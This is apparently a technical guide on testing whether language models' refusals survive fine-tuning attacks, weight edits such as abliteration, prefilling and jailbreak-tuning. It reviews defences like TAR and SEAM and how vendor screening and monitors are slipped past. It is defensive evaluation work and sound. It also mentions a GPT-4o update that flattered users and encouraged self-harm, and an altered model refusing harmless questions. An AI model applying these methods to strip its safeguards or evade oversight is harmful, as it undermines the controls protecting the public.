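| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Close to the original, except on GPT-4.1 mini |
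| Google Cloud | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | Not reported |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | Not reported |

Under the most effective kind of attack, the models' harmfulness scores were close to the maximum, at about 0.8 or more. The paper plots a 95% interval around each score without listing the numbers, but with the 60 prompts used in the test, the margin of error on an average of 0.8 is at most about 0.10. If the models started near zero, sampling error can't account for scores that high.

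*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the research institute FAR.AI, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80%. Each prompt got an answer from at least seven of the more than 30 attack versions tried, so there did not seem to be any prompts that the models would always refuse.

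There is less evidence on retained capability. Murphy and colleagues gave the four OpenAI models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of its 57 subjects. For a model that answers about 80% correctly, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, so the test would detect serious damage but could miss a small loss. They report no MMLU results or similar test for the Google and Anthropic models, so an evaluator who applies a 10% limit on capability loss can't confirm that those models' scores would count.

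That gap matters because a badly damaged model can score very well. One version of the DeepSeek model in the FAR.AI test refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93%, higher than the version the team chose to report. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse.

Published attacks have succeeded despite vendors' screening, but the screening did have some effect. Murphy and colleagues found that the attacks published in 2023 no longer worked, and Amazon's checks blocked some of their runs on Claude, leaving gaps in the Claude results. The scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come only from attacks that got through.

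Jobs averaged $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours, so the attacks were cheap for an organisation of any size. When OpenAI made GPT-4.1 available for fine-tuning, the team used a known recipe to produce a version without safeguards. This took ten minutes of engineering time, and less than an hour including training. This excludes the months of work that produced the recipe.

### One endpoint, two strengths of data

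Google's service did not screen training data at the time, so the team could train the same model through the same endpoint on a wholly harmful dataset and on one diluted with harmless examples, then compare the results.

The wholly harmful dataset produced the more harmful model in both cases, by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap also varied with the attack. If data screening had kept an evaluator from using the stronger dataset, the result would have been badly misleading for Gemini 1.5 Flash but roughly right for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

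Murphy and colleagues think the gap was smaller on Gemini 2.0 Flash because that model was easier to attack. The diluted data had already raised its score almost to the maximum, so the stronger data could add little. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned the harmful behaviour more slowly, and its score was still well below the maximum.

Suppose one model scores 0.40 after a weak attack and 0.90 after a strong one, while another scores 0.80 and 0.92. An evaluator who measured only the first model might add 0.50 to every weak-attack score, which would give the second model an impossible 1.30 on a scale that ends at 1. An evaluator who measured only the second model would add 0.12 and predict 0.52 for the first, which actually reaches 0.90. Multiplying by a fixed ratio doesn't help, since the ratio is 2.25 for the first model and 1.15 for the second.

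A ceiling can also hide differences between models that reach it. One model might lose its refusals after training on ten harmful examples and another only after a thousand, yet both could score 0.9 after five thousand and look equally vulnerable from those scores alone. To see the difference, the evaluator has to also test the models after fewer training examples, or switch to a measure that still has room to rise, such as accuracy on difficult questions with known answers.

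The Gemini comparison changed the data but kept Google's adapter and training service, so even the higher score is a lower bound on what someone with the weights could reach. It also doesn't separate the effects of the number of harmful examples and their share of the dataset. It included no capability test, so some of the gain from wholly harmful data might have come with a loss of usefulness.

### Why no correction factor follows

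Experiments on open-weight models, where researchers can apply both a weak and a strong attack to the same weights, lead to the same conclusion. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and a small share of harmful data, to represent the weaker attackers that some defences assume. They tuned each defence against this attack, then also tested it against a full-strength one.

| Defended model | Score after the weakened attack | Score after the full-strength attack | Smallest correction needed |
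|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster | 0.07 | At least 0.82 | +0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.22 | At least 0.82 | +0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B base model with Booster | 0.41 | At least 0.82 | +0.41 |

The weak-attack scores differ by a factor of nearly six, but all three models ended up above 0.8, so a low score after a weak attack did not indicate how the model would do against a strong one. The defences may have widened the spread, because the researchers had tuned them against the same weak attack. A vendor might do something similar, without meaning to mislead anyone, by adjusting its safety training until the model withstands the attacks its endpoint permits.

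A correction measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, including Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models. Abliteration means removing refusals by editing the weights without fine-tuning. After a search of 100 trials per model, the newer release kept more of its refusals in some pairs and fewer in others. Only one increase, in the Olmo pair under one of the two methods, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

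Murphy and colleagues found that several newer closed models seemed more vulnerable to fine-tuning than older ones. This doesn't conflict with the result for direct editing, which is a different attack. Neither result gives reason to expect that a vendor's next model will be harder to strip of its safety training than the one an evaluator was able to test.

How much protection a vendor's screening provides also depends on the model. Judging by the Gemini results, forcing an attacker to use diluted data would have protected 1.5 Flash far more than 2.0 Flash. Murphy and colleagues suggest that vendors may need to set the sensitivity of their checks according to how easily each model loses its safeguards. A vendor that kept its old thresholds for a more vulnerable model would have weaker protection.

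### Dose, training settings and choice of attack

A single endpoint score mixes the effects of the data, the training settings and the attack. Murphy and colleagues separated these effects on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which they fully controlled. For each of four attacks, they trained each model with four amounts of harmful data, from 10 to 100 examples, and five learning rates, and scored it after each of five epochs. This gave 20 training runs and 100 scores for each attack on each model. They also trained the models on harmless data alone.

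Harmfulness generally rose with the dose of harmful examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Training on harmless data alone had a limited effect, which was about the same at every learning rate and number of epochs. In these tests, more training therefore amplified the effect of the harmful examples but was not enough by itself to remove the refusals.

The four attacks had similarly little effect when the dose, learning rate and number of epochs were all low, and did about equally well, close to the maximum, when all three were high. The choice of attack made a large difference only between these extremes.

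If a vendor's settings limit how long and how strongly a model can be trained, an evaluator testing through the endpoint could try four quite different attacks, get low scores from all of them, and take this as strong evidence that the safety training is robust. The scores might be low only because none of the attacks had enough training to work.

The team's GPT-4 results give a rough idea of the size of each effect on a commercial model. At one low dose, GPT-4 still refused 95% of requests and scored 0.03 after three epochs on plain harmful examples. Another attack with the same dose and number of epochs cut the refusal rate to 39% and raised the score to 0.46. An evaluator who had tried only the plain examples would have reported that GPT-4's refusals had barely changed.

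The number of epochs mattered much less in the team's tests, where going from three to four or five changed no attack's score by more than 0.09. But two extra epochs sharply weakened GPT-3.5's refusals in one of Qi and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 may have gone through a similar change before the third epoch, or there may have been too little harmful data to cause one.

The dose of harmful examples changed how much the choice of attack mattered. With no harmful examples, one of the stronger attacks scored only 0.01 higher than plain fine-tuning after three epochs. The gap was 0.32 at the lowest nonzero dose and 0.51 at the highest. At the highest dose, it fell to 0.24 after a fourth epoch. So an evaluator can't assume that one attack's advantage over another at a single setting holds at other settings.

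Refusal rates alone do not show the full difference between attacks. After three epochs, GPT-4 refused 52% of requests under one attack and 53% under another, but the harmfulness scores were 0.36 and 0.20. The judge rated the answers from the second attack as far less convincing.

On GPT-4o, plain harmful fine-tuning scored about 0.35, and a different attack scored at least twice that. But no single attack is reliably the best. At 95% confidence, the leading method could be ranked as the most effective on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

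An attacker who can search many settings can do well even with a mediocre method. In Hossain and colleagues' 40-setting searches, six malicious fine-tuning attacks all had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. When the vendor fixes most of the settings, a customer depends much more on having a good method.

### How a short search can miss a working attack

Even where the endpoint permits a successful attack, an evaluator with a small budget may not find it. Suppose that a share *s* of the possible settings would remove the safeguards, and the evaluator picks *k* of them independently at random. The chance of finding at least one that works is

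$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If one setting in ten works, an evaluator has a 27% chance of finding one in three tries and a 98.5% chance in forty. At $50 a job, three tries cost $150 and forty cost $2,000. An evaluator who stops after three tries would, nearly three times in four, find no working setting and wrongly conclude that the safeguards held.

| Share of settings that work | 3 tries | 8 tries | 40 tries |
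|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 57% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 6% | 15% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 8% | 33% |

These shares are invented, and nobody knows the true share for a closed model in advance, but the table is still useful for planning. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of finding an attack that works in one setting out of ten needs to budget for 29 jobs.

The vendor's checks also reduce the number of models the evaluator can score. In the coastguard example, only eight of the 30 attempts to remove the refusals produced a model to score. If one setting in ten works, scoring 30 models gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that does, while scoring eight gives 57%. The real chance is probably lower than 57%, because the vendor is more likely to stop the attempts that would have worked. For a claim about the weights, the evaluator should therefore report a search of eight models,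 not 30.

The calculation assumes that each try is independent, which can make a long search look more thorough than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator has chosen a type of attack that works in one setting out of five, and a 50% chance that the chosen type never works on this model. On average, one setting in ten still works. The chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is now 24%, which is not much worse than before. With forty tries, the chance is still only 50%, because changing the learning rate doesn't help if the attack is the wrong type. The evaluator would do better to split the 40 jobs among several types of attack.

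A search can also do better than the formula suggests, because an evaluator who sees harmfulness rising with the number of epochs can try more epochs next instead of picking settings at random. This doesn't work when every early attempt scores near zero or the vendor blocks the jobs without giving a score, because the evaluator then has no trend to follow.

An attacker with the weights has an easier search, because nobody can reject the file or withhold the result.

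### Is a tunable closed model close to an open one?

Readers of this evidence disagree about whether a fine-tuning endpoint makes a closed model about as risky as an open one. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI wrote that closed models with fine-tuning APIs are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". It said that bypassing their safeguards is as easy and affordable as bypassing those of open models, and advised policymakers to focus on how people use models rather than on whether the weights are public. Murphy and colleagues go further, arguing that companies should treat releasing any tunable model as releasing its "evil twin", a version with the same abilities and no safeguards.

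The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Its chapter on open-weight models says that open-weight and closed models can both have safeguards, but that these are "much easier to remove for open-weight models". It adds that developers can't monitor the use of open-weight models as easily as that of closed models, and can't recall the weights.

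Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides' evidence supports different claims. The Stanford brief and Murphy and colleagues tested what a customer can do through a vendor's service, and their results refute the endpoint claim for the models and dates they tested. The *International AI Safety Report* covers what anyone can do with downloaded weights, and it compares open-weight models with closed models of every kind. Its table of access levels lists fine-tuning APIs as a form of closed access, but its comparison of safeguards doesn't treat them separately. Safety training is plainly harder to remove from a closed model that customers can't fine-tune than from an open one, and as of December 2026 customers can't fine-tune the leading vendors' flagship models.

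Some of the same people accept both points. Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, and Kellin Pelrine, who worked on both FAR.AI studies, also co-wrote the Casper et al. paper, which describes open weights as a distinct and harder risk-management problem.

Disagreement remains over the words "just as easy". The Stanford brief relied on an endpoint that accepted openly harmful files in 2023, but those attacks had stopped working by 2025. Someone with the weights doesn't need a new method each time a vendor tightens its checks. Similar final scores don't prove equal ease, because both kinds of model scored near the top of the scale, where differences in the effort needed no longer show. The brief was right that customers could remove the safeguards, but it overstated how similar that made the two kinds of access.

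Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses the similarity between the two kinds of access to argue that restricting the release of weights leaves the underlying weakness to fine-tuning in place and may push users towards unsupervised services. His technical argument rests mainly on Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment and adds no new measurement of that similarity. He also gives little weight to what a vendor can do during and after an attack.

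Monitoring can cut an attacker's search short. The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues missed 44% of malicious fine-tuning jobs, but an attacker who has to search must get past such a monitor repeatedly. Suppose that one attempt in ten would work, that the vendor matches the agent by catching each attempt with a probability of 56.2%, and that it closes the account for good the first time. The chance that the attacker ever gets a working model is then

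$$\frac{0.1\times 0.438}{1-0.9\times 0.438}\approx 0.07$$

Without monitoring, forty tries would succeed 98.5% of the time, but with monitoring, even unlimited tries succeed only about 7% of the time.

The real protection is likely to be smaller. An attacker can open new accounts, or practise on an open-weight model and arrive with a method that works the first time. A monitor that misses one attempt will also tend to miss similar ones, so its chances of catching each attempt aren't independent. A vendor can't easily improve detection by accepting more false alarms, either. When Egler and colleagues let the agent flag 5% of harmless jobs instead of 1%, its detection rate rose only to 60.1%.

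Vendors can also filter what an altered model produces. *Illusory Safety* argues that a simple output filter would have stopped its attacks on the closed models, and criticises the developers for not using one. It expects more sophisticated attacks to get past such a filter.

A vendor can also withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The hosts of closed models can also give every user a fix at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on users to install it.

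Withdrawal limits how long an attacker can use an altered model, but it can't take back answers already given. It helps most against misuse that needs the model for months, such as running a large fraud, and least against a single request for dangerous instructions. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but its policy allows a faster timeline when safety requires it.

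An agency deciding whether to rely on a tunable model's refusals should therefore assume, as Murphy and colleagues do, that a determined customer can remove them. An agency deciding whether to host a copy, or how well to guard one, should give more weight to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report identified no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but a thief would escape every control that a vendor has over its customers. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, any version that a customer has stripped of its safeguards through OpenAI's endpoint will stop working too, but a stolen copy would keep running.

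## Running the test on the weights

An evaluator who has a model's weights can run every attack that a fine-tuning API allows and many others. They can choose any training data and method, try hundreds of settings, look at the model's internal activity, edit the weights directly and repeat a run exactly. Nearly all published tests of this kind use open-weight models, and most of those are much smaller than the models that agencies want to buy.

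### What weight access adds

The largest practical gain from direct access to the weights is that testers can run more trials. Hossain and colleagues ran 360 on each model, 40 for each of nine attacks. At the prices and waiting times Murphy and colleagues reported for fine-tuning APIs, 360 jobs run one after another would cost $18,000 and take 22 to 60 days. At the speed of their runs on small open-weight models, the same number of jobs would take less than four days.

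An evaluator who has the weights can also repeat a run exactly by using the same code and switching off every source of randomness. Qi and colleagues did this with a defence called RepNoise. They reproduced the published result and then changed one thing at a time, so they knew which change made the defence fail. An endpoint customer can't reliably repeat a run exactly, because the vendor may alter its service between runs.

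An evaluator with the weights can measure the model after any training step, while OpenAI and Microsoft offer their customers only the last three checkpoints. The evaluator can also test changes that involve no training. Casper and colleagues list several that can weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). People often quantize a model simply to run it on cheaper hardware. A buyer that compresses its copy should therefore repeat the safety test afterwards, even if it never fine-tunes the model.

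### A wide search on 21 models

The 21 models in TamperBench come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence added by researchers. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tune the model on harmless data and six fine-tune it on harmful data. The other attack alters the model's internal values while it runs, without changing the weights.

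Within the 10% limit on capability loss, the worst case was above 0.74 for every model. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

The report on a weight-level test should give the starting score beside the worst case, because a model can have a high final score even if the attack removed little of its safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so most of its harmfulness came from weak safety training.

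The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. Its average score was only 0.02 higher than that of ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data. An evaluator short of time could therefore learn most of what matters from one well-tuned attack, but would understate the worst case for some models. Even all nine attacks together give only a lower bound, because none of them makes the direct edit to refusals described next.

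Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful examples | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

Size gave no protection within this range. But three comparisons across two model families can't show what happens in frontier systems, which are probably much larger and have had different safety training. The best public evidence from a larger model is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, in which further training cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running a fine-tuning attack before release.

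TamperBench therefore gives good reason to expect that some attack will work on a frontier model's weights, but it doesn't establish what the model would score after the attack or how much the attack would cost. A vendor that claims its model is an exception should be able to show a similarly broad search for attacks.

### One direction behind refusal

The clearest example of an attack with no equivalent through a vendor's API comes from research on how models refuse requests. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, in which some numbers rise and others fall together. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, add more of it, or remove it.

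In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They used the difference between each model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions to find candidate directions, then chose one for each model.

The researchers then tested whether this direction caused refusals or merely accompanied them. When they erased it from the models' activity, refusals of 100 harmful instructions fell sharply. When they added it, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one altered model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because changing one direction could either reduce or induce refusals.

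A direct edit to the weights can make the same change permanent. It needs no training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5. The edited models lost little ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, down from 79.9% before the edit, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

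An endpoint customer can't make or check such an edit because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes, users of a closed model can't access its weights or internal states. Even an evaluator who tried everything the endpoint permits would therefore leave this attack untested. Fine-tuning through the endpoint may happen to weaken the same direction, but the customer sees only the model's answers. The vendor's defences don't apply to the edit, because there is no training file or finished model for the vendor to check before deployment.

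The edit's effectiveness can depend on the system prompt. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% when given its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 62.9% without it. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% in both conditions. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so an evaluator who tested only with it would have badly underestimated the risk from Llama-2.

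Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for larger models or for proprietary frontier models. They also can't say what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something with no simple name. A closed model could plausibly have a single removable direction too, but only someone with its weights can test for that risk.

### Training a model to withstand attacks

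Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating attacks during training. The best-known method is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The rest of the training repeats a cycle: take the current model, fine-tune a temporary copy as an attacker would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

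$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\right]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

As in the definition of removability, *a*(θ) is the model after attack *a*. *L*_safety is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and *L*_ability is high when the original has lost ordinary skills. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two terms. Tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack would take a lot of computation, so as a shortcut the method calculates the correction on the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

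The formula also shows why the protection may be narrow. The developer minimises an average over 𝒜_train, the attacks simulated in training, while removability is the maximum over every attack available to a weight holder. TAR simulates only fine-tuning, so it may not protect against other kinds of attack or against fine-tuning runs unlike the simulated ones.

SEAM, a more recent defence, aims to arrange the weights so that changes that make the model better at harmful tasks also make it worse at ordinary ones. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data should end up with a model that has lost more capability than any reasonable limit allows. This protection works only if the attacker trains the model.

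Hossain and colleagues found that most defences made little difference against their attacks. In one set of tests, they applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the average without a defence on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

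A TAR model released by the method's designers did better, with a worst case 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But the defense also made it much less capable. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Such damage can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a less capable model also gives worse answers to harmful requests. The usual limit on capability loss misses this damage because it compares the attacked model with the defended one, so an evaluator should also compare the defended model with the original. If a vendor's defence has already halved the model's score before any attack, a buyer is unlikely to want the model, however well it resists attack.

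### Attacks without fine-tuning

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two methods that involve no fine-tuning. One was abliteration, the direct edit that removes a refusal direction, and the other was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue.

Prefilling alone had a modest effect on the 8-billion-weight Llama models, but abliteration had a much larger one. Varying the layer edited and the strength of the edit gave 96 configurations for each model. A request counted as a success if at least one of the configurations tried produced a harmful answer. The table shows the success rate for randomly chosen configurations on three sets of harmful requests.

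| Defence and test set | No attack | 1 configuration | 5 | 10 | 20 | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 4% | 16% | 28% | 49% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 5% | 22% | 36% | 56% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 5% | 12% | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 30% | 52% | 59% | 66% | 77% |

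An evaluator who tried one random configuration on SEAM would have found success rates of 4% or 5% and might have concluded that the safeguard worked. The full search raised those rates to between 73% and 96%. The undefended model reached 85% on BeaverTails and 97% on the other two sets, so SEAM offered little protection against this attack, and less than TAR did.

The last column overstates how harmful any single edited model is, because it pools the successes of 96 different ones. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so some of the pooled successes may be false.

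Kuo and colleagues give a better measure of how a single edited model performs, because they used separate requests to choose the most promising configuration and then tested only that one. Against SEAM, the attack succeeded on 58% of requests from BeaverTails, 84% from AdvBench and 8% from HarmBench. Against TAR, the rates were 6%, 30% and 40%. The five most promising configurations together reached 90% against SEAM on HarmBench, compared with 8% for the one chosen. A single edited model can therefore undo much of SEAM's protection, but the result depends heavily on the configuration.

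TAR's exact advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. The main comparison gives the full search a 33% success rate on HarmBench, but the paper's other figure is 77%. The two can't describe the same search, since five random configurations already reached 52%. For AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%. In a later test on BeaverTails requests with a different judge, abliteration succeeded against a TAR-defended Llama model 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the table. The success rate against TAR also varied by model family, and on models with one to two billion weights it was 16% for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma.

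The edits caused little further damage. On MMLU, the SEAM model went from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single edit, and the TAR model from 47.4% to 48.4%. The defences had done more damage, since the undefended model scored 68.0%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* supports the general finding with different models. Its tests covered Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that involved no training substantially raised the rate of harmful answers.

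Developers can respond by also simulating abliteration during training. When Kuo and colleagues did this on a Gemma model that already had TAR, the success rate of abliteration fell from 76% to 55%. Without TAR, it fell from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. These are improvements, but a safeguard that still fails on about half of harmful requests would be little use to a buyer worried about theft.

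### How small changes overturned claims of durability

A team can have full access to the weights and still run too weak a test. Qi and colleagues showed this by repeating the evaluations of two published defences. They used the models the designers had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack the designers said their defences could resist.

RepNoise is a defense that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating the test would give the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. When they replaced the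 designers' training code with a widely used library, the attack succeeded more consistently.

Changing the random seed was also enough to break TAR, as in the three repeated attacks described earlier. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. The designers' results had shown that LoRA largely defeated the defence, but they did not stress this in their general claims. Of their 28 attacks, 20 used the same training data with different settings, so the attacks were less varied than the number implies.

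Even the wording around the questions could change the result. An early TAR model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice biology test, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, so it still had knowledge that the original test had missed. The next version of TAR fixed this weakness but was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

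Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR had failed. In those runs, the training loss rose sharply in the first few steps, probably because very large updates had damaged the model. A gentler start to training avoided the jump, and the attack then worked reliably. TAR's designers had seen a similar problem in an early version of the method, which disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack.

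An early jump in the training loss is therefore another reason not to count a failed attack as evidence that a defence works. Repeating the important attacks with several seeds, both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and a second training program would have exposed most of the problems Qi and colleagues found.

Independent tests have often produced lower figures than designers claim. Casper and colleagues report that designers of defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other teams, the best defence resisted several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio. Still, a buyer should put more weight on a test by someone who was trying to break the safeguard than on one by its designer.

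### Tampering as a guide to worst-case behaviour

Testing the weights can also help evaluators judge what users without access to the weights could do. People may invent new jailbreak prompts after a model's release, and evaluators can't test prompts that don't exist yet. Che and colleagues asked whether attacks on the weights could give a cautious estimate of what such prompts might achieve.

"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" reports tests on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been trained with various methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology. The researchers attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of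 the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The results for three of the suppression methods show how much a prompt-only test can miss. The biology scores are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The conversation score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation score before attack |
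|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering shows that the model keeps nearly all its knowledge after representation rerouting, although the method looks almost perfect when tested with prompts alone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps, and a single step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight suppression methods.

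TAR appears to be the exception, but the model could barely hold a conversation. Sixteen steps may also have been too few. Qi and colleagues attacked a TAR model for 1,000 steps, and their best runs scored above 60% on the same kind of test. A developer who tested for only 16 steps could therefore have reported strong resistance where a 1,000-step test would have shown failure.

These experiments mostly measured suppressed knowledge rather than refusals. Che and colleagues repeated them on nine versions of the same model with different refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicts success with the other. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A vendor could reasonably use tampering as an extra stress test for a closed model, but it should keep testing prompts, since the private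 attack did better on five of the 65.

### What the filters add

A test on the weights leaves out the separate programs that a vendor runs around its model, so it can greatly overstate the risk from the vendor's service. Suppose an altered model gives harmful answers to 90% of test requests, and the vendor's output filter catches 95% of those answers. A customer would then receive harmful answers to 4.5% of the requests, while someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter and would receive them for the full 90%.

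An evaluator who tests the weights directly can't calculate how the fine-tuned model would score behind the vendor's filters by multiplying the test score by the filters' usual error rate. Fine-tuning may change the style of the model's answers, so filters that work well on the original model could miss more of them. The vendor would have to run the fine-tuned model behind its real filters, or let the evaluator do so.

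A buyer that hosts its own copy of the model can add filters too. These may stop ordinary staff from misusing the model, even if someone has weakened its refusals. They don't protect against an administrator who can switch them off, or anyone who copies the weights to another machine. The score without filters is the right measure of the risk from those people.

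## Getting better evidence when the weights are out of reach

Most evaluators of a closed model will never get its weights, but a vendor can still give them more access than ordinary customers have. For example, it might turn off screening on its fine-tuning endpoint or let a vetted team work with the weights on its premises. Evaluators can measure different things under each arrangement, but in each case they must take something on trust.

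| Option | What it measures | What the evaluator takes on trust | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint with the checks lifted | How far the vendor's own training methods can remove refusals | The vendor trained the model it sells, on the file as submitted | Weight-holder claim, as a closer lower bound |
| Fine-tuning test that the developer runs to the evaluator's design | How far the chosen attacks can remove refusals | The developer ran every attack properly and reported every result | Weight-holder claim |
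| Helpful-only model | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | It has the same abilities as the model on sale | None of the three, but it shows what is at stake if the weight-holder claim fails |
| Supervised work on the weights | Whatever the evaluator has the time and tools to try | The copy matches the model on sale | Weight-holder claim, and the accident claim for a buyer that will host a copy |
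| Similar open-weight model | Whether the evaluator's attacks work on a model of that kind | The closed model resembles it | None directly, but it checks the evaluator's method |

### An endpoint with the checks lifted

In the coastguard example, the vendor stopped 22 of the 30 attempts to remove the refusals, and the best remaining model scored 0.15. Suppose the vendor lifts its data screening and deployment check for the evaluator's account, the evaluator repeats the same 30 attempts, and the best score within the capability limit is 0.70. This result disproves the claim that a weight holder can't remove the safeguards within 500 steps, but it doesn't affect the endpoint claim, because the checks still apply to ordinary customers. The difference of 0.55 is a reasonable estimate of what the checks contributed, since the model, the files and the training methods were the same both times.

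If the best score had stayed at 0.15, the evaluator could rule out the checks as the main reason for the failures, but the vendor's small adapter or its limit on training might still explain them. An evaluator who negotiates this kind of access should therefore also ask for longer training, a checkpoint from every epoch and unfiltered answers.

The permission should be in writing and name the account and the model version. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that developers could suspend researchers for testing their models, and that few had an adequate appeals process. It also found that most developers disclosed too little about changes to their models and filters for others to reproduce a result.

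### What a helpful-only model leaves out

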